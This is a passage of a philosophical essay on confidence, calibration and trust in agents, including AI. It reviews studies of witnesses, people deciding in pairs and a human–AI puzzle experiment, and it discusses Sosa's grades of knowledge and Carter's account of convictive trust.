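People can reasonably lose more trust in a confident witness than in a hesitant one after an error. Suppose H thinks it equally likely that a witness's "absolutely sure" statements are right 99 per cent of the time or 80 per cent of the time. An error is 20 times as likely in the second case, so one error lowers H's estimate of the reliability of her sure statements from about 90 to 81 per cent. Now suppose H thinks it equally likely that a hesitant witness's statements are right 70 or 50 per cent of the time. One error lowers that estimate only from 60 to 57.5 per cent, and H learns nothing from it about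 how reliable she is when she is sure.

The reversal is harder to justify, because in this example the confident witness's sure statements are still much more likely to be right than the hesitant witness's unsure ones, even after the error. To prefer the hesitant witness, H must think that the confident witness says she is sure whether or not she has good grounds. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reached a similar conclusion from two further experiments with opposing witnesses. In their view, witnesses are credible if their beliefs were justified.

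*Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (Tenney et al., 2011) separates confidence from accuracy more cleanly, in four experiments with adults and with children aged five and six. People heard two witnesses describe an accident. Each witness got one fact right and one wrong. One was confident about both, while the other was confident about the fact she got right and hesitant about the one she got wrong. Both then gave further facts with confidence, and the listeners chose whom to believe.

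On the accuracy account, H has no reason to prefer either witness, because each was right half the time. On the repaired definition, H should look at how often each was right when confident. The witness who was always confident got one of two confident statements right, while the one who had hesitated made only one confident statement and got it right. Starting from a uniform prior, H should give the next confident statement a 0.5 probability of being right if it comes from the always-confident witness and 0.67 if it comes from the other. The adults chose the witness who had hesitated. The children chose the one who was always confident, and so did adults who were doing a second task at the same time. So using a record of someone's confidence takes effort, and a busy truster may rely on confidence alone.

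The paper calls this property calibration and defines it as how well confidence predicts the likelihood of being correct. With only two statements from each witness, the experiment can't separate calibration from discrimination.

Younger children can at least use a record of accuracy. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, showed 96 four- and five-year-olds videos of two women talking about animals. Half the children first saw one woman hesitantly make true statements, such as that whales live in the water, while the other confidently said that whales live in the ground. When the two women later disagreed about unfamiliar animals, these children sided with the confident woman 40.5 per cent of the time, compared with 58.8 per cent for children who had not seen the earlier videos. Among those who had seen them, the younger half sided with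 her about half the time and the older half 32 per cent of the time.

A recent preprint, *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026), finds a similar order of development. The researchers asked people which of two blocks made a machine play music. An informant recommended one block, either with certainty or as a guess, and the other block then turned out to work better. Over five studies, the researchers compared people's later choices with a statistical model of the informant.

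In the model, an informant who knows about a block almost always describes it correctly, and one who doesn't know has to guess. The model also includes her self-knowledge, meaning how well she can tell whether she knows or is guessing. A wrong guess that she admits is a guess therefore does little to discredit what she later says with certainty, whereas a confident error suggests that she can't tell when she knows. The full model fitted adults best. A version that tracked past accuracy but not self-knowledge fitted four-year-olds better, and three-year-olds showed only limited signs of tracking accuracy.

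Earlier findings on four-year-olds are mixed. Gelpí and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which children of that age accepted information from someone who had admitted not knowing something, but not from someone who had been confidently wrong. They also explain that overconfidence can be spotted without knowing someone's track record, when the person is sure of a fact that nobody could know. Five- and six-year-olds believed a person who claimed to know how many leaves are on all the trees in the world. Older children deferred to confident people only about things that can be known, such as the number of bones in a rabbit.

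### When two people share their confidence

How people judge a witness's credibility is easier to study than whether their judgements lead to better decisions. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) measured the decisions directly. Pairs of people saw two very brief displays, each with six striped patches, and said which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person first chose alone, and if the two disagreed, they discussed it and made a joint choice.

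The researchers measured how sensitive each person and each pair was to differences in contrast. They then compared the pairs' results with the best performance possible under four assumptions about what the partners share. In the table, s₁ and s₂ are the partners' sensitivities.

| What the partners share | Pair's best sensitivity | Partners with 1 and 1 | Partners with 1 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
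| Their choices, with a coin toss to settle disagreements | (s₁ + s₂) / 2 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Their choices, and they learn from feedback who is better | The larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Their confidence | (s₁ + s₂) / √2 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| What each saw and how noisy it was | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.03 |

Two partners who share only their confidence should do better together than either would alone if they are about equally good, but worse than the better partner alone if the weaker one's sensitivity is less than about 41 per cent of the other's.

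In the first experiment, 15 pairs of similarly able partners did better together than the better partner did alone. In the second, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added noise to the displays. Pairs still gained when both partners' displays had the same amount of noise, but not when only one partner's did. Most pairs whose weaker partner fell below the limit did worse than the better partner alone. These results fitted the confidence-sharing model and ruled out the other models, although the researchers could not exclude that partners shared more information and used it badly.

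Two further experiments separated the value of hearing a partner's confidence from the value of knowing the partner's record. In one, 14 pairs learned the correct answer after each question but could tell each other only their choices. These pairs did no better than their more accurate member. In the other, 11 pairs could talk but never learned whether they were right, and they still gained from working together. Knowing a partner's record was therefore no substitute for hearing the partner's confidence in each answer, as H would expect under the repaired definition. However, the samples were small, and the whole study used one visual task.

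The loss to unequal pairs is consistent with Good's theorem. The better partner could have avoided it by ignoring the other, but couldn't tell from the other's confidence how noisy the signal was. The difference in contrast varied from one question to the next, so a person could be fairly confident because of a strong signal with a lot of noise or a weak signal with little noise. A partner who hears only "fairly confident" doesn't know which it was, and gives the noisier signal too much weight. This problem would not arise in the left-or-right case, because the true value is always 1 or −1 and a calibrated probability already takes the noise into account. Two agents with sigmas of 1 and 4 who combined their probabilities correctly would be right about 85 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the better one alone.

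Following whoever is more confident has the same limitation. *Does interaction matter?* reports that this rule was as accurate as discussion when partners were nearly equally reliable, but less accurate when they were not. A review, *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, adds that unequal pairs did badly even when the same partner had the extra noise throughout, so they apparently did not learn to discount that partner. Unequal pairs no longer had this disadvantage when they used a non-verbal confidence scale provided by the experimenters, but pairs of similar ability gained less from the scale than from talking freely.

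People also use the same words and numbers for different degrees of certainty, as *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes. In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) studied how much this matters for general knowledge questions with two possible answers. They formed 105 pairs of students according to how confident each student tended to be across tasks. Each student answered alone and then again, either without contact, after seeing the partner's answer and numerical confidence, or after a discussion.

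| Pair | Gain in accuracy after seeing the partner's answer and number | Gain after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Both usually less confident | 8.7 points | 6.6 points |
| One of each | 4.6 points | 10.3 points |
| Both usually more confident | 5.9 points | 10.4 points |

People did not reliably improve when they answered a second time without contact. The mixed pairs gained least from seeing numbers, possibly because they gave too much weight to the more confident partner's numbers. They gained more than twice as much from talking. Discussion lets people ask *why* a partner is sure, which a number does not reveal.

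These figures need some caution. The tests were unreliable even after the researchers cut them from 22 questions to 10, and the students always saw each other's confidence ratings before any discussion. They also saw their partner's answer with the rating, so the gain did not come from confidence alone. Blanchard and colleagues cite earlier work by Asher Koriat in which partners followed the more confident answer on questions where confidence was misleading, and pairs did worse than individuals.

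### An AI that reports its confidence

If confidence helps H choose which answers to rely on, it should improve H's decisions without necessarily making H trust A more. Chiu (2026) found this pattern in a master's thesis from Taiwan, *The reciprocal influence of human and AI metacognition in human–AI collaboration*. Sixty-five people worked with an AI on a Chinese version of Connections, a puzzle in which players sort words into related groups. For only some of them, the AI expressed its confidence, admitted that it might be wrong and asked for a joint judgement.

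People who received these cues found more correct groups and submitted fewer wrong ones. They noticed the cues but didn't report greater overall trust in the AI or greater satisfaction with it. Chiu concludes that the cues made the AI's suggestions easier to assess.

This is a sensible response, because calibrated confidence should make H trust some answers more and others less without changing the average. A questionnaire about overall trust would record no change, even though H now makes better decisions. An AI whose calibrated confidence made people trust *all* its answers more would mislead them.

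The thesis is weaker evidence that confidence caused the improvement. The AI produced the cues by proposing a grouping, criticising it and then settling on a final suggestion, and this process may also have improved the suggestions. Chiu checked the AI's behaviour in both conditions, but a modest difference would be hard to rule out with 65 people in four groups.

Chiu also used a dot-comparison task to estimate each participant's M-ratio, a measure of how well they judged their own answers. Participants with high scores solved no more of the puzzles than those with low scores, but they questioned the AI more and rejected its proposed groupings more often. Those with low scores were more likely to let the AI take the lead when it gave no sign of its confidence. A single session gives only a rough M-ratio, so some participants were probably in the wrong group. Pairing high-scoring participants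 with an AI that signalled its confidence did not reliably produce the best results.

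## What does Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge add?

A truster can use an agent's confidence as evidence, but does not need it if the agent's record is good enough. Someone who still wants to require self-assessment could argue that an agent without it has only an inferior kind of knowledge. Ernest Sosa, on whose work Muntean draws, distinguishes along these lines between a lower grade, which he calls animal knowledge, and a higher grade, which he calls reflective knowledge, though humans have plenty of both.

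### Accurate, adroit and apt

Sosa treats a belief as a performance with an aim, like an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. Suppose one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second blows it back onto the target. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it owes its success to the wind. Similarly, a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from a competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence. Sosa defines animal knowledge as apt belief.

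On the accuracy account, lucky successes count along with apt ones. Suppose a student knows the answers to 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions and guesses the rest, each from four options. She will get about 85 right, but only 80 of her answers are apt. Someone relying on her answers to that test can use the 85 per cent figure, but if the next test offers no options, her score will fall to 80. If H thinks about aptness, H will therefore ask why A has been right so far.

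On Sosa's view, a competence has three parts. Carter and McKenna, in *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge*, illustrate them with his example of a driver. The *seat* of her competence is the structure in her brain and body that she keeps even when asleep or drunk. To be in the right *shape*, she must also be awake, sober and alert. Her *situation* is right if she has control of a vehicle and the road and lighting are suitable. An agent that judges left and right keeps the seat of its competence in fog, but it is no longer in the right situation.

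According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, an overview of his work, Sosa has held since 2010 that the conditions in which a society values good performance help determine what counts as a competence. For example, nobody calls a driver incompetent because she can't drive in total darkness.

### Three versions of reflective knowledge

Sosa has changed his account of the higher grade of knowledge. Carter and McKenna distinguish three versions. The table applies each one to their example of Helen, who sees a tree and believes it is a tree.

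| Version | What it requires besides apt belief | Helen |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Understanding how the belief arose and how it fits with other beliefs | She knows that she is looking at the tree in daylight with good eyes, and that she is in a park |
| 2007 | An apt belief that the first belief is apt | She judges, correctly and competently, that her belief about the tree is apt |
| 2010–2015 | A competence to judge one's own chances, which guides the first belief | She accepts that it is a tree because she judges that she can see well enough, and would have held back in fog |

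In the first version, "understanding" is just more animal knowledge, about where a belief came from and what else supports it. Sosa sums up the second version as "apt belief aptly noted". In the third, he calls the best knowledge "knowing full well".

Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, allows the higher-level assessment to be quick and subconscious, since people would otherwise have very little reflective knowledge. But Grimm (2014), in *The Value of Reflection*, warns that if subconscious monitoring is enough, any animal that monitors itself reliably will have reflective knowledge, and so will young children. That might include the rats that waited longer after correct choices. Grimm avoids this result by assuming that a reflective knower must actually reflect. Muntean needs the more permissive reading, just as he needs a broad definition of metacognition.

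### What Diana gains by choosing her shots

Unlike a competition archer, who has to shoot when her turn comes, Sosa's hunter Diana can choose her shots. She therefore needs two competences, one for hitting targets and one for deciding which shots to take. In *Interview with Ernest Sosa*, he adds that her choice depends on things like how many arrows she has left and whether the hunt is nearly over.

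Either competence can succeed without the other. Diana may choose a shot well and still miss. Or she may shoot in a storm after drinking, when she is only just sober enough and the wind happens to drop. That shot can be apt, but she was foolish to take it. In Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations* (2021), the archer who makes a "fully apt" shot aims at aptness as well as accuracy, and achieves both through competence.

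Suppose Diana hits nine times in ten at close range and three times in ten from far away, and a day's hunting offers ten shots at each range. If she takes every shot, she will hit 12 times and miss 8. If she takes only the close ones, she will hit 9 times and miss once.

Suppose she knows exactly how poor her long shots are but takes them anyway. Her close hits are apt, and she aptly believes that they are, so they match the 2007 version of reflective knowledge. But she misses 8 times. Her knowledge of her own ability prevents misses only if it guides her choice, and the third version adds this requirement. Skipping the long shots would also lose her three hits, so if arrows are plentiful and a miss does no harm, she should take every shot.

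Someone considering a question can also hold back by suspending judgement. Sosa says that to decide properly between affirming, denying and suspending, people must assess their own skill, shape and situation. The agent that says "unsure" when its signal is near zero does something similar, though it assesses only the signal.

### Barney and the barn façades

Barney looks at a barn and correctly believes that it is one. He doesn't know that most of the apparent barns in the area are façades, which he could not tell from real ones. On Sosa's view, Barney has animal knowledge, because his eyesight is good and he is looking at a real barn. It does not matter how easily he could have been looking at a façade. Sosa compares him to a basketball player in an indoor arena, whose shots are apt even if high winds would have spoiled them at every other venue nearby.

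Until recently, Sosa denied that Barney has reflective knowledge. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith thought this inconsistent, because if Barney's eyesight still counts as a competence when he could easily have been wrong, so should his competence to judge his eyesight. Carter and McKenna reply that the second competence is an ability to tell whether the first is in place. Barney lacks that ability here, because a façade would look the same to him. The basketball player can shoot well without being able to tell whether conditions are right.

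This defence is reasonable, but Sosa has since given up the verdict it supports. As *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* explains, he now grants Barney reflective knowledge as well. In his 2021 theory, people who perform well may take some background conditions for granted without being negligent. He also added a still higher grade, "secure knowledge full well".

Neither verdict settles what a truster should do. Suppose H knows that nine in ten apparent barns in the area are façades, and Barney points at one and says, "That's a barn." H should give this a probability of 10 per cent. Barney may be looking at a real barn and know that he is, but H cannot tell this from his statement, because Barney would say the same about a façade just as confidently. If Sosa's present view is correct, Barney even has reflective knowledge, but H still has no good reason to rely on him.

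### Is reflective knowledge only more animal knowledge?

Kornblith attacked Sosa's distinction most fully in his book *On Reflection* (2012). One objection is that reflective knowledge, in the 2007 version, is simply animal knowledge that one has animal knowledge. Helen knows that there is a tree, and she knows that she knows it, which philosophers already called second-order knowledge. Kornblith compares Sosa's distinction to one between knowledge gained after consulting friends and knowledge gained without consulting them. Consultation may be useful, but nobody thinks it produces a different *kind* of knowledge.

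Perrine, in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, replies that animal and reflective knowledge are distinct kinds because they involve two general kinds of skill. Carter and McKenna reject this reply because consulting friends also takes skill and would then produce a third kind of knowledge. They rely on guidance instead. In the latest version, Helen must have both pieces of knowledge, and her view of her own competence must guide how she forms her belief about the tree.

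Diana's case supports them, because her results improve only when her knowledge of her ability guides her shooting. It also shows that Kornblith's question about whether such knowledge is of a special kind matters little to a truster, because H benefits when it prevents errors, either way.

### Does reflection make beliefs more reliable?

Sosa once argued that reflective knowledge has a better chance of being right. Kornblith replied that reflection often just makes people feel better about beliefs they already have. He cited evidence that the colours of campaign materials influence how trustworthy people find politicians, and that people who examine the sources of their beliefs tend to overlook such influences. In *Reflection On*, Smithies describes one of the best-known studies, by Nisbett and Wilson. People choosing between identical pairs of socks strongly favoured those on the right,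 but they were unaware of this preference and explained their choices by differences in texture or colour that did not exist.

Smithies answers with three studies in which reflection helped:

- People solved a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi better when they had to give a reason for each move.
- Deliberation reduced people's tendency to give more to a single identified victim than to victims described by statistics.
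- People who reflected on traumatic experiences had better health afterwards.

Only the puzzle study clearly measured whether people got something right. The trauma study measured health. Carter and McKenna note that deliberation in the charity study reduced gifts to identified victims without increasing gifts to the others. Whether that was an improvement is a moral question. They concede that the evidence is still inconclusive. They say that reflection sometimes has benefits, but that nobody should base a theory of knowledge on the assumption that it generally does.

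Perrine thinks Kornblith's evidence concerns the wrong ability. People who can't identify what caused a belief may still learn which of their sources to rely on, just as a driver who knows nothing about engines can notice that her car is running badly and take it to a mechanic. Suppose one newspaper is right about 95 per cent of disputed facts and another about 75 per cent, and their errors are independent. A reader who notices the difference and follows the better paper whenever they contradict each other will be right about 86 per cent of the time in those cases, compared with half the time for a reader who picks a paper at random.

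The sock study tested whether people can explain a choice, and there was no correct pair to choose. But someone who trusts an agent needs some sign of when it is likely to be wrong. Experiments on confidence are better evidence of whether people can give such a sign, and the results are more encouraging, since people's confidence usually rises and falls with their accuracy even if they can't say why.

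### Would a perfect but unreflective knower lack anything?

Kornblith also imagines an agent that is as reliable as possible and never reflects. If such an agent could be ideal, reflection has no special value of its own. Carter and McKenna reply that the agent would miss many truths about its own beliefs. They add that an ideal knower would understand things, and that philosophers disagree about whether reliable belief is enough for understanding.

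Neither reply shows that the agent's knowledge of trees or barns is any worse. Grimm calls it trivial to say that reflective knowledge is better because it includes additional knowledge. He also argues that understanding often needs no reflection. If his coffee spills, he understands why once he learns that he bumped the desk with his knee, which is a fact about the desk, not his eyesight. H would have no use for this agent's confidence either, because a perfect agent's calibrated confidence would always be 100 per cent and could never change H's decision.

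Grimm doubts that reflection makes a belief more reliable, even in ordinary people. He imagines seeing a neighbour's dog in the yard and then learning from a vision laboratory that his eyesight is excellent. His belief about the dog is no more reliable than before. If he ought to doubt his eyesight until he has checked it, he ought to doubt the laboratory's results until he has checked them too, and so on without end. He concludes that reflection matters for a more ethical reason, because people who endorse truth as a worthwhile aim make their beliefs more fully their own.

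Grimm questions whether monitoring alone could create this sort of autonomy. He imagines a supermarket where a central system keeps the reliable automatic doors running and shuts down the faulty ones for repair. He is right that this does not make the doors autonomous, but the doors left in service are more reliable as a group. Shoppers therefore benefit from the monitoring, even though it has none of the value Grimm finds in reflection.

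Carter and McKenna also defend the distinction by appealing to scepticism. A belief is *safe* if it is true in most of the nearby possible situations in which the person holds it. People dream so often that the possibility of dreaming is always nearby, which makes ordinary perceptual beliefs unsafe. If all knowledge had to be safe, people would know very little about the world, but if none had to be, it would be hard to explain why Barney seems not to know. With two grades of knowledge, Sosa could require safety only of the reflective grade. But this solution relied on the claim that Barney lacks reflective knowledge, which Sosa no longer holds.

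### When does a second level help?

Michaelian (2012), in *(Social) Metacognition and (Self-)Trust*, has a model that makes the question of reliability more precise. A source, such as memory, produces outputs, and a filter endorses some and rejects others. The reliability of the whole process is the share of endorsed outputs that are correct:

P(correct | endorsed) = P(correct and endorsed) / [P(correct and endorsed) + P(wrong and endorsed)]

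Suppose 70 per cent of the source's outputs are correct, and the filter endorses 90 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, it endorses 63 that are correct and 9 that are wrong, so 87.5 per cent of what it endorses is correct. It also rejects 7 correct outputs. A filter that endorsed 60 per cent of both kinds would reject 28 correct outputs without raising reliability above 70 per cent.

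The same filter is worth less when the source is better. The table gives its results for 100 outputs.

| Correct outputs from the source | Share of endorsed outputs that are correct | Errors removed | Correct outputs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 56% | 49 | 3 |
| 50 | 75% | 35 | 5 |
| 70 | 87.5% | 21 | 7 |
| 90 | 96% | 7 | 9 |
| 98 | 99% | 1.4 | 9.8 |

If a source is right 70 per cent of the time, using the filter is better than accepting everything when the harm from an error is more than a third of the benefit from a correct output. If the source is right 98 per cent of the time, the harm must be more than seven times the benefit. Michaelian also counts speed and the number of truths a process delivers among its merits, so a filter may not be worth having even if it improves reliability.

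He uses the model to argue that people need to monitor their own memories more than they need to monitor other people for lies. In experiments where half the statements are lies, people detect them with only about 54 per cent accuracy. In one model he cites, people accept about 78 per cent of honest statements and 65 per cent of lies. If 90 per cent of statements are honest, about 91.5 per cent of those that such a listener accepts will be honest, which is only a slight improvement. Out of every 100 statements, the listener rejects about 20 honest ones and catches 3 or 4 lies.

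Michaelian argues that memory is different because it also produces imagined events and altered versions of real ones. People can often detect these because memories of real events tend to contain more vivid detail about sights, places and times. He admits that nobody can measure precisely how often memory is accurate or how well people detect its errors, so this half of his argument is less secure.

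A filter could use general knowledge about the source, information about how it produced a particular output, or features of the output itself. General knowledge that applies equally to all outputs can't separate the good ones from the bad. Someone who knows only that her memory is right 70 per cent of the time can only accept all her memories or reject them all. This is why the laboratory's report didn't improve Grimm's belief about the dog. A reflective knower becomes more accurate only if her view of her competence changes from case to case, as Diana's changes with distance, or lets her choose between sources.

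Schmitt's *Reflective Knowledge*, a review of Sosa's 2009 book of the same name, describes how such guidance could work. People keep beliefs from sources they consider reliable and drop the rest. If they are generally right about their sources, their remaining beliefs become more reliable on average.

H can benefit from a filter without knowing that it exists. Suppose the filter that endorses 72 outputs in 100 is inside A, and A doesn't answer when the filter rejects an output. H sees an agent that answers 72 per cent of questions and gets 87.5 per cent of those answers right. H can learn both figures from A's record, which is all the accuracy account requires.

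### Can an agent vouch for its own faculties?

To use a filter well, an agent needs some idea of how reliable it is, but it may have only its own faculties to judge by. Sosa accepts that this seems viciously circular. A woman might test her colour vision by looking at a hundred walls. Each time, she notes what colour the wall looks, looks again to see what colour it is, and finds that she was right. She would get the same perfect score if red lights were shining on every wall.

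Sosa replies that using one's faculties to support a view of those faculties can be a virtuous circle. Schmitt explains this with an example Sosa took from Descartes. If shifting every letter on a page of gibberish by one place turns it into good sense, that result supports the guess about the code. Likewise, if people's many perceptual beliefs fit together with the view that their senses are reliable, the fit supports both the beliefs and the view. The two grades of knowledge help because people can start with animal knowledge from their senses and use it to reach reflective knowledge about those senses.

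Schmitt thinks there is a simpler solution. He holds that a person can be justified in believing that a wall is red without having a justified belief, or even an assumption, about whether her eyesight is reliable.

As with an agent's redescribed beliefs, a second signal provides a real test only if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two independent signals agree about 73 per cent of the time when each is right 84 per cent of the time, but only about 52 per cent of the time when each is right 60 per cent of the time. An agent can therefore estimate its accuracy from how often the signals agree. But they would also agree 73 per cent of the time if each were *wrong* 84 per cent of the time, so the agent can't rule out from agreement alone that it is consistently misled.

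The truster, H, can avoid this circle by comparing A's answers with the facts. H has to rely on H's own senses to do that, so the sceptic can ask the same question about H. But anyone who tests anything faces this difficulty, and it gives H no reason to prefer an agent that vouches for itself.

### Does a truster need the agent to know reflectively?

Sosa writes that the higher grade of knowledge is not "required for proper trust in our first-order beliefs". He thinks it would be impractical to examine our memories, or what other people tell us, as we go through an ordinary day.

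Sosa's examples also include people who know things they can't vouch for. Someone may know who directed a film but have no idea where he learned it or how good the source was. Sosa thinks this can still be excellent animal knowledge if he acquired the belief reliably and his memory has preserved it. Similarly, a blindsight patient who doesn't know about his ability has only animal knowledge of what is in the blind part of his visual field. If the patient has been right in 90 of 100 tests, H has good reason to rely on his next answer in the same conditions, even if the patient calls it a guess.

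If Sosa is right about the value of reflective knowledge, it is better *for the knower*, but this does not show that other people need the knower to have it. A customer could admire Diana's judgement about which shots to take and still buy venison from a hunter who shoots at everything, because the customer pays only for what the hunter brings home. The person who supplies the hunter's arrows has more reason to care about his judgement, since bad shots waste arrows. Carter has since applied the same standards to the truster, whose decision to rely on someone can, like a shot, be well or badly chosen.

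H still sometimes needs more from A than an answer. Sosa mentions courts, laboratories and criminal investigations, where people have to weigh the available reasons rather than simply report what they remember. Perrine adds that when the telescope was new, a scientific community could reasonably doubt it even if it was reliable, so its users had to explain and argue for what they saw.

In such cases H has little or no record to go on, but A's account of how it reached its answer can partly make up for that. H should still check whether such accounts have accompanied correct answers in the past, because the people in the sock study also gave reasons for their choices.

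## Whose awareness counts, the truster's or the agent's?

A customer who buys venison from an unreliable hunter may have chosen badly, whatever the hunter knows about himself. Carter (2019), in *On behalf of a bi-level account of trust*, applies Sosa's standards for archery and belief to this kind of choice. He treats trusting someone as a performance with an aim, which the truster can carry out well or badly.

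### Trusting as a performance

When H trusts A with something, H aims for A to take care of it as entrusted. H's trust is successful if A does so. It is competent if it comes from a disposition to trust successfully often enough in suitable conditions. How often is enough depends on the activity. A baseball player who gets a hit in only about 30 per cent of attempts can be a competent hitter, but someone who falls off a bicycle more than half the time can't ride one. Carter doesn't specify how often trust must succeed for the disposition to count as competent.

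Conditions are suitable only if H is of sound mind and nobody has tricked or pressured her into trusting. The risk to H and the effort and skill that A needs must also be within normal bounds. If an impostor would convince even the most cautious person that he is a doctor, a patient who believes him has not shown that she is a poor judge of doctors. Someone who trusts badly in normal conditions may be too naive or too cynical about other people. She may also misjudge how much she would lose from a betrayal, or how much A would gain.

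Trust is apt only when it succeeds because of the truster's competence, so it can be both competent and successful without being apt. In one of Carter's cases, Inspector Pazzi is trying to catch an art thief and relies on a museum curator, Dr. Fell, who has always been trustworthy. The thief turns out to be Fell's lover. Fell tosses a coin to decide whether to betray Pazzi, and it lands in Pazzi's favour. Pazzi chose sensibly given what he knew, but his trust is not apt because it succeeded through the coin toss.

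Mr. X trusts aptly, but only just. He has read *The Art of the Deal* and several books by Tony Robbins, and he overestimates his influence over people. He tells Mrs. Y a secret when the risks are ordinary, and she keeps it. His trust is apt because he judges people well enough in ordinary cases. But he would have told her just as readily if she could have made a fortune from the secret with little risk of detection, and his judgement is unreliable in such cases.

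Unlike Mr. X, Sherlock knows where his competence ends, but he doesn't act on that knowledge. He needs Mrs. Hudson to carry out an important task, and he correctly judges that he is unlikely to go wrong in trusting her. Then, out of boredom, he tosses a coin to decide. The toss comes up for trust, and she does what he asked. Carter calls trust convictive when it is apt and the truster's competent assessment of the risk guides it to aptness, which is Sosa's full aptness applied to trust. Sherlock's trust isn't convictive, because he based his decision on the coin toss and not on his assessment.

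### What may a truster take for granted?

If H had to rule out every possible danger, nobody would trust convictively. Carter points out that a poker player can play a hand as well as anyone could without asking whether the lights might go out, even if the power nearly failed that evening. He then applies the same point to a loan that A repays online.

Many things could have spoiled the loan. Someone could have drugged H, clouding her judgement. Online banking could have crashed worldwide, leaving A to work out a complex repayment using mathematics that few people know. Oligarchs could have wrecked the currency, giving A much more to gain by keeping the money. Hackers could have stolen H's identity, so that even an honest borrower would have struggled to find the right person to pay. In Carter's view, H may assume that none of this has happened, even if all of it easily could have. Her shape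 and situation can't be normal unless these background conditions hold, but monitoring them isn't part of the skill of trusting.

Mr. X's inflated view of his own charm is different, because judging whom to trust with what is the skill in question. H also knows nothing about the dangers she may ignore. If she had read that hackers were stealing lenders' identities that week, she should have given repayment a lower probability, and ignoring the danger would no longer have been rational.

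### From the truster to the agent

Muntean cites this account in support of his own, but he assigns the assessment to the agent rather than the truster. Carter says that convictive trust is guided by "the truster's (second-order) assessment of risk". In Muntean's summary, H is guided by "A's second-order assessment of risk in making a decision". Muntean also transfers the requirements of proper shape and situation from H to A. He presents all this as Carter's view, without mentioning the change.

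The two requirements are independent. Suppose a hiker needs a guide to cross a snowfield.

| | The guide assesses his own reliability | The guide does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The hiker assesses her own judgement of guides** | She knows that she can tell good guides from bad ones at home but not abroad, so she hires one at home. He turns back when he can't read the snow. | She chooses with the same care. Her guide has an excellent record but is equally sure of every slope. |
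| **The hiker does not** | She hires the first guide she meets. He happens to be one who turns back when he can't read the snow. | She hires the first guide she meets, and he is sure of every slope. |

The careful hiker whose guide is always sure can satisfy only Carter's requirement, while the careless hiker whose guide knows when to turn back satisfies only Muntean's.

Some of Carter's reasoning still applies when the agent makes the assessment. The lesson of Sherlock's case applies to guides too, since a guide who suspects that a slope is unsafe and crosses it anyway gains nothing from his suspicion. An agent that doesn't know its limits, like Mr. X, will also tend to exceed them, but H can prevent this if she knows A's limits and asks for nothing outside them. The agent can also protect the truster. If Mrs. Y had warned Mr. X that she would be tempted to sell a more valuable secret, her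 self-knowledge would have made up for his lack of it.

Carter's argument about value doesn't carry over to a requirement on the agent. He holds that apt trust is better than lucky trust because it is an achievement, a success that the truster owes to her own skill. The careless hiker's choice of guide is no more skilful if he turns out to know his limits. Carter also uses this point to separate trust from reliance. Whether reliance succeeds depends only on what the other party does, but a person who trusts also aims to choose well, which is up to her. A requirement on the agent can't separate the two this way.

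Convictive trust also differs from rational trust, which Muntean set out to define, because convictive trust has to succeed. If the careful hiker's guide makes the only serious mistake of his career, her trust was rational but not convictive. Pazzi's trust was rational on his evidence, although it wasn't even apt. Carter's definitions are for judging how well someone has trusted after the result is known, whereas H needs a standard to apply before A acts.

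### Does inspection destroy trust?

Annette Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy beforehand. Carter illustrates the worry with an example from Wanderer and Townsend, in which a parent hires a babysitter, goes out for the evening, and spends it watching her through a hidden camera. Collecting evidence about whether the babysitter is trustworthy seems rational, but by doing so the parent fails to trust her. Anyone who holds that reflection improves trust therefore has to explain why it doesn't destroy it.

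Carter replies that a convictive truster mainly examines herself. The parent can ask whether she is a good judge of babysitters, whether she is too tired to choose well tonight, and whether the stakes are higher than she is used to. None of this involves watching the babysitter. Carter says in a note that he has bypassed the puzzle rather than solved it, because he doesn't show which of the claims behind it is false.

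Even this self-examination needs some information about other people. The parent can't find out whether she is a good judge of babysitters without learning how earlier ones behaved. But before she hires anyone new, she can learn much of that from what her children tell her and from the state of the house.

Muntean, whose assessment is about the agent, can't give this reply, but could reply instead that A does the monitoring, so H doesn't have to. A babysitter who phones to say that the baby has a temperature and she isn't sure what to do has told the parent more than the camera would, without being spied on. This works as long as H takes A's reports on trust. However, the metacognitive account requires A's self-assessment to be informative, and H can usually establish that only by comparing A's reports with the results. A parent who checks the camera to see whether the babysitter phones at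 the right moments is monitoring her again.

*Therapeutic trust* (Carter, 2022) reduces the conflict by distinguishing between limiting the damage if things go wrong and making it less likely that they will. A parent who lends a teenager the car can limit the damage by buying extra insurance, or lower the risk by hiring a team to ride along. Carter argues that buying insurance is compatible with trusting the teenager. He allows that trusting someone's word may be a special case, because a person who looks for further evidence that a statement is true no longer seems to be taking the speaker's word for it.

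In the left-or-right case, if H checks the 30 answers that A marks as unsure, she isn't trusting A's word on those. She is still trusting A on the other 70, and trusting A to have marked the right ones. She uses A's confidence to decide which answers to trust. Baier's worry is also less pressing for the two accounts that Muntean compares, because they concern predictive trust. Auditing cashiers may spoil a friendship, but it doesn't make the bank's estimate of their accuracy any worse.

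### Agents who know their limits and say so

Karen Jones, who held in 1996 that only things with wills can be trusted, later provided a better precedent than the one Muntean cites for the view that the agent's awareness counts. *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of her 2012 article, distinguishes two kinds of trustworthiness. A has *basic* trustworthiness towards H in some area if A is competent in that area and would treat the fact that H is counting on A as a compelling reason to act. A has *rich* trustworthiness if A can also reliably signal to H the areas in which A has basic trustworthiness.

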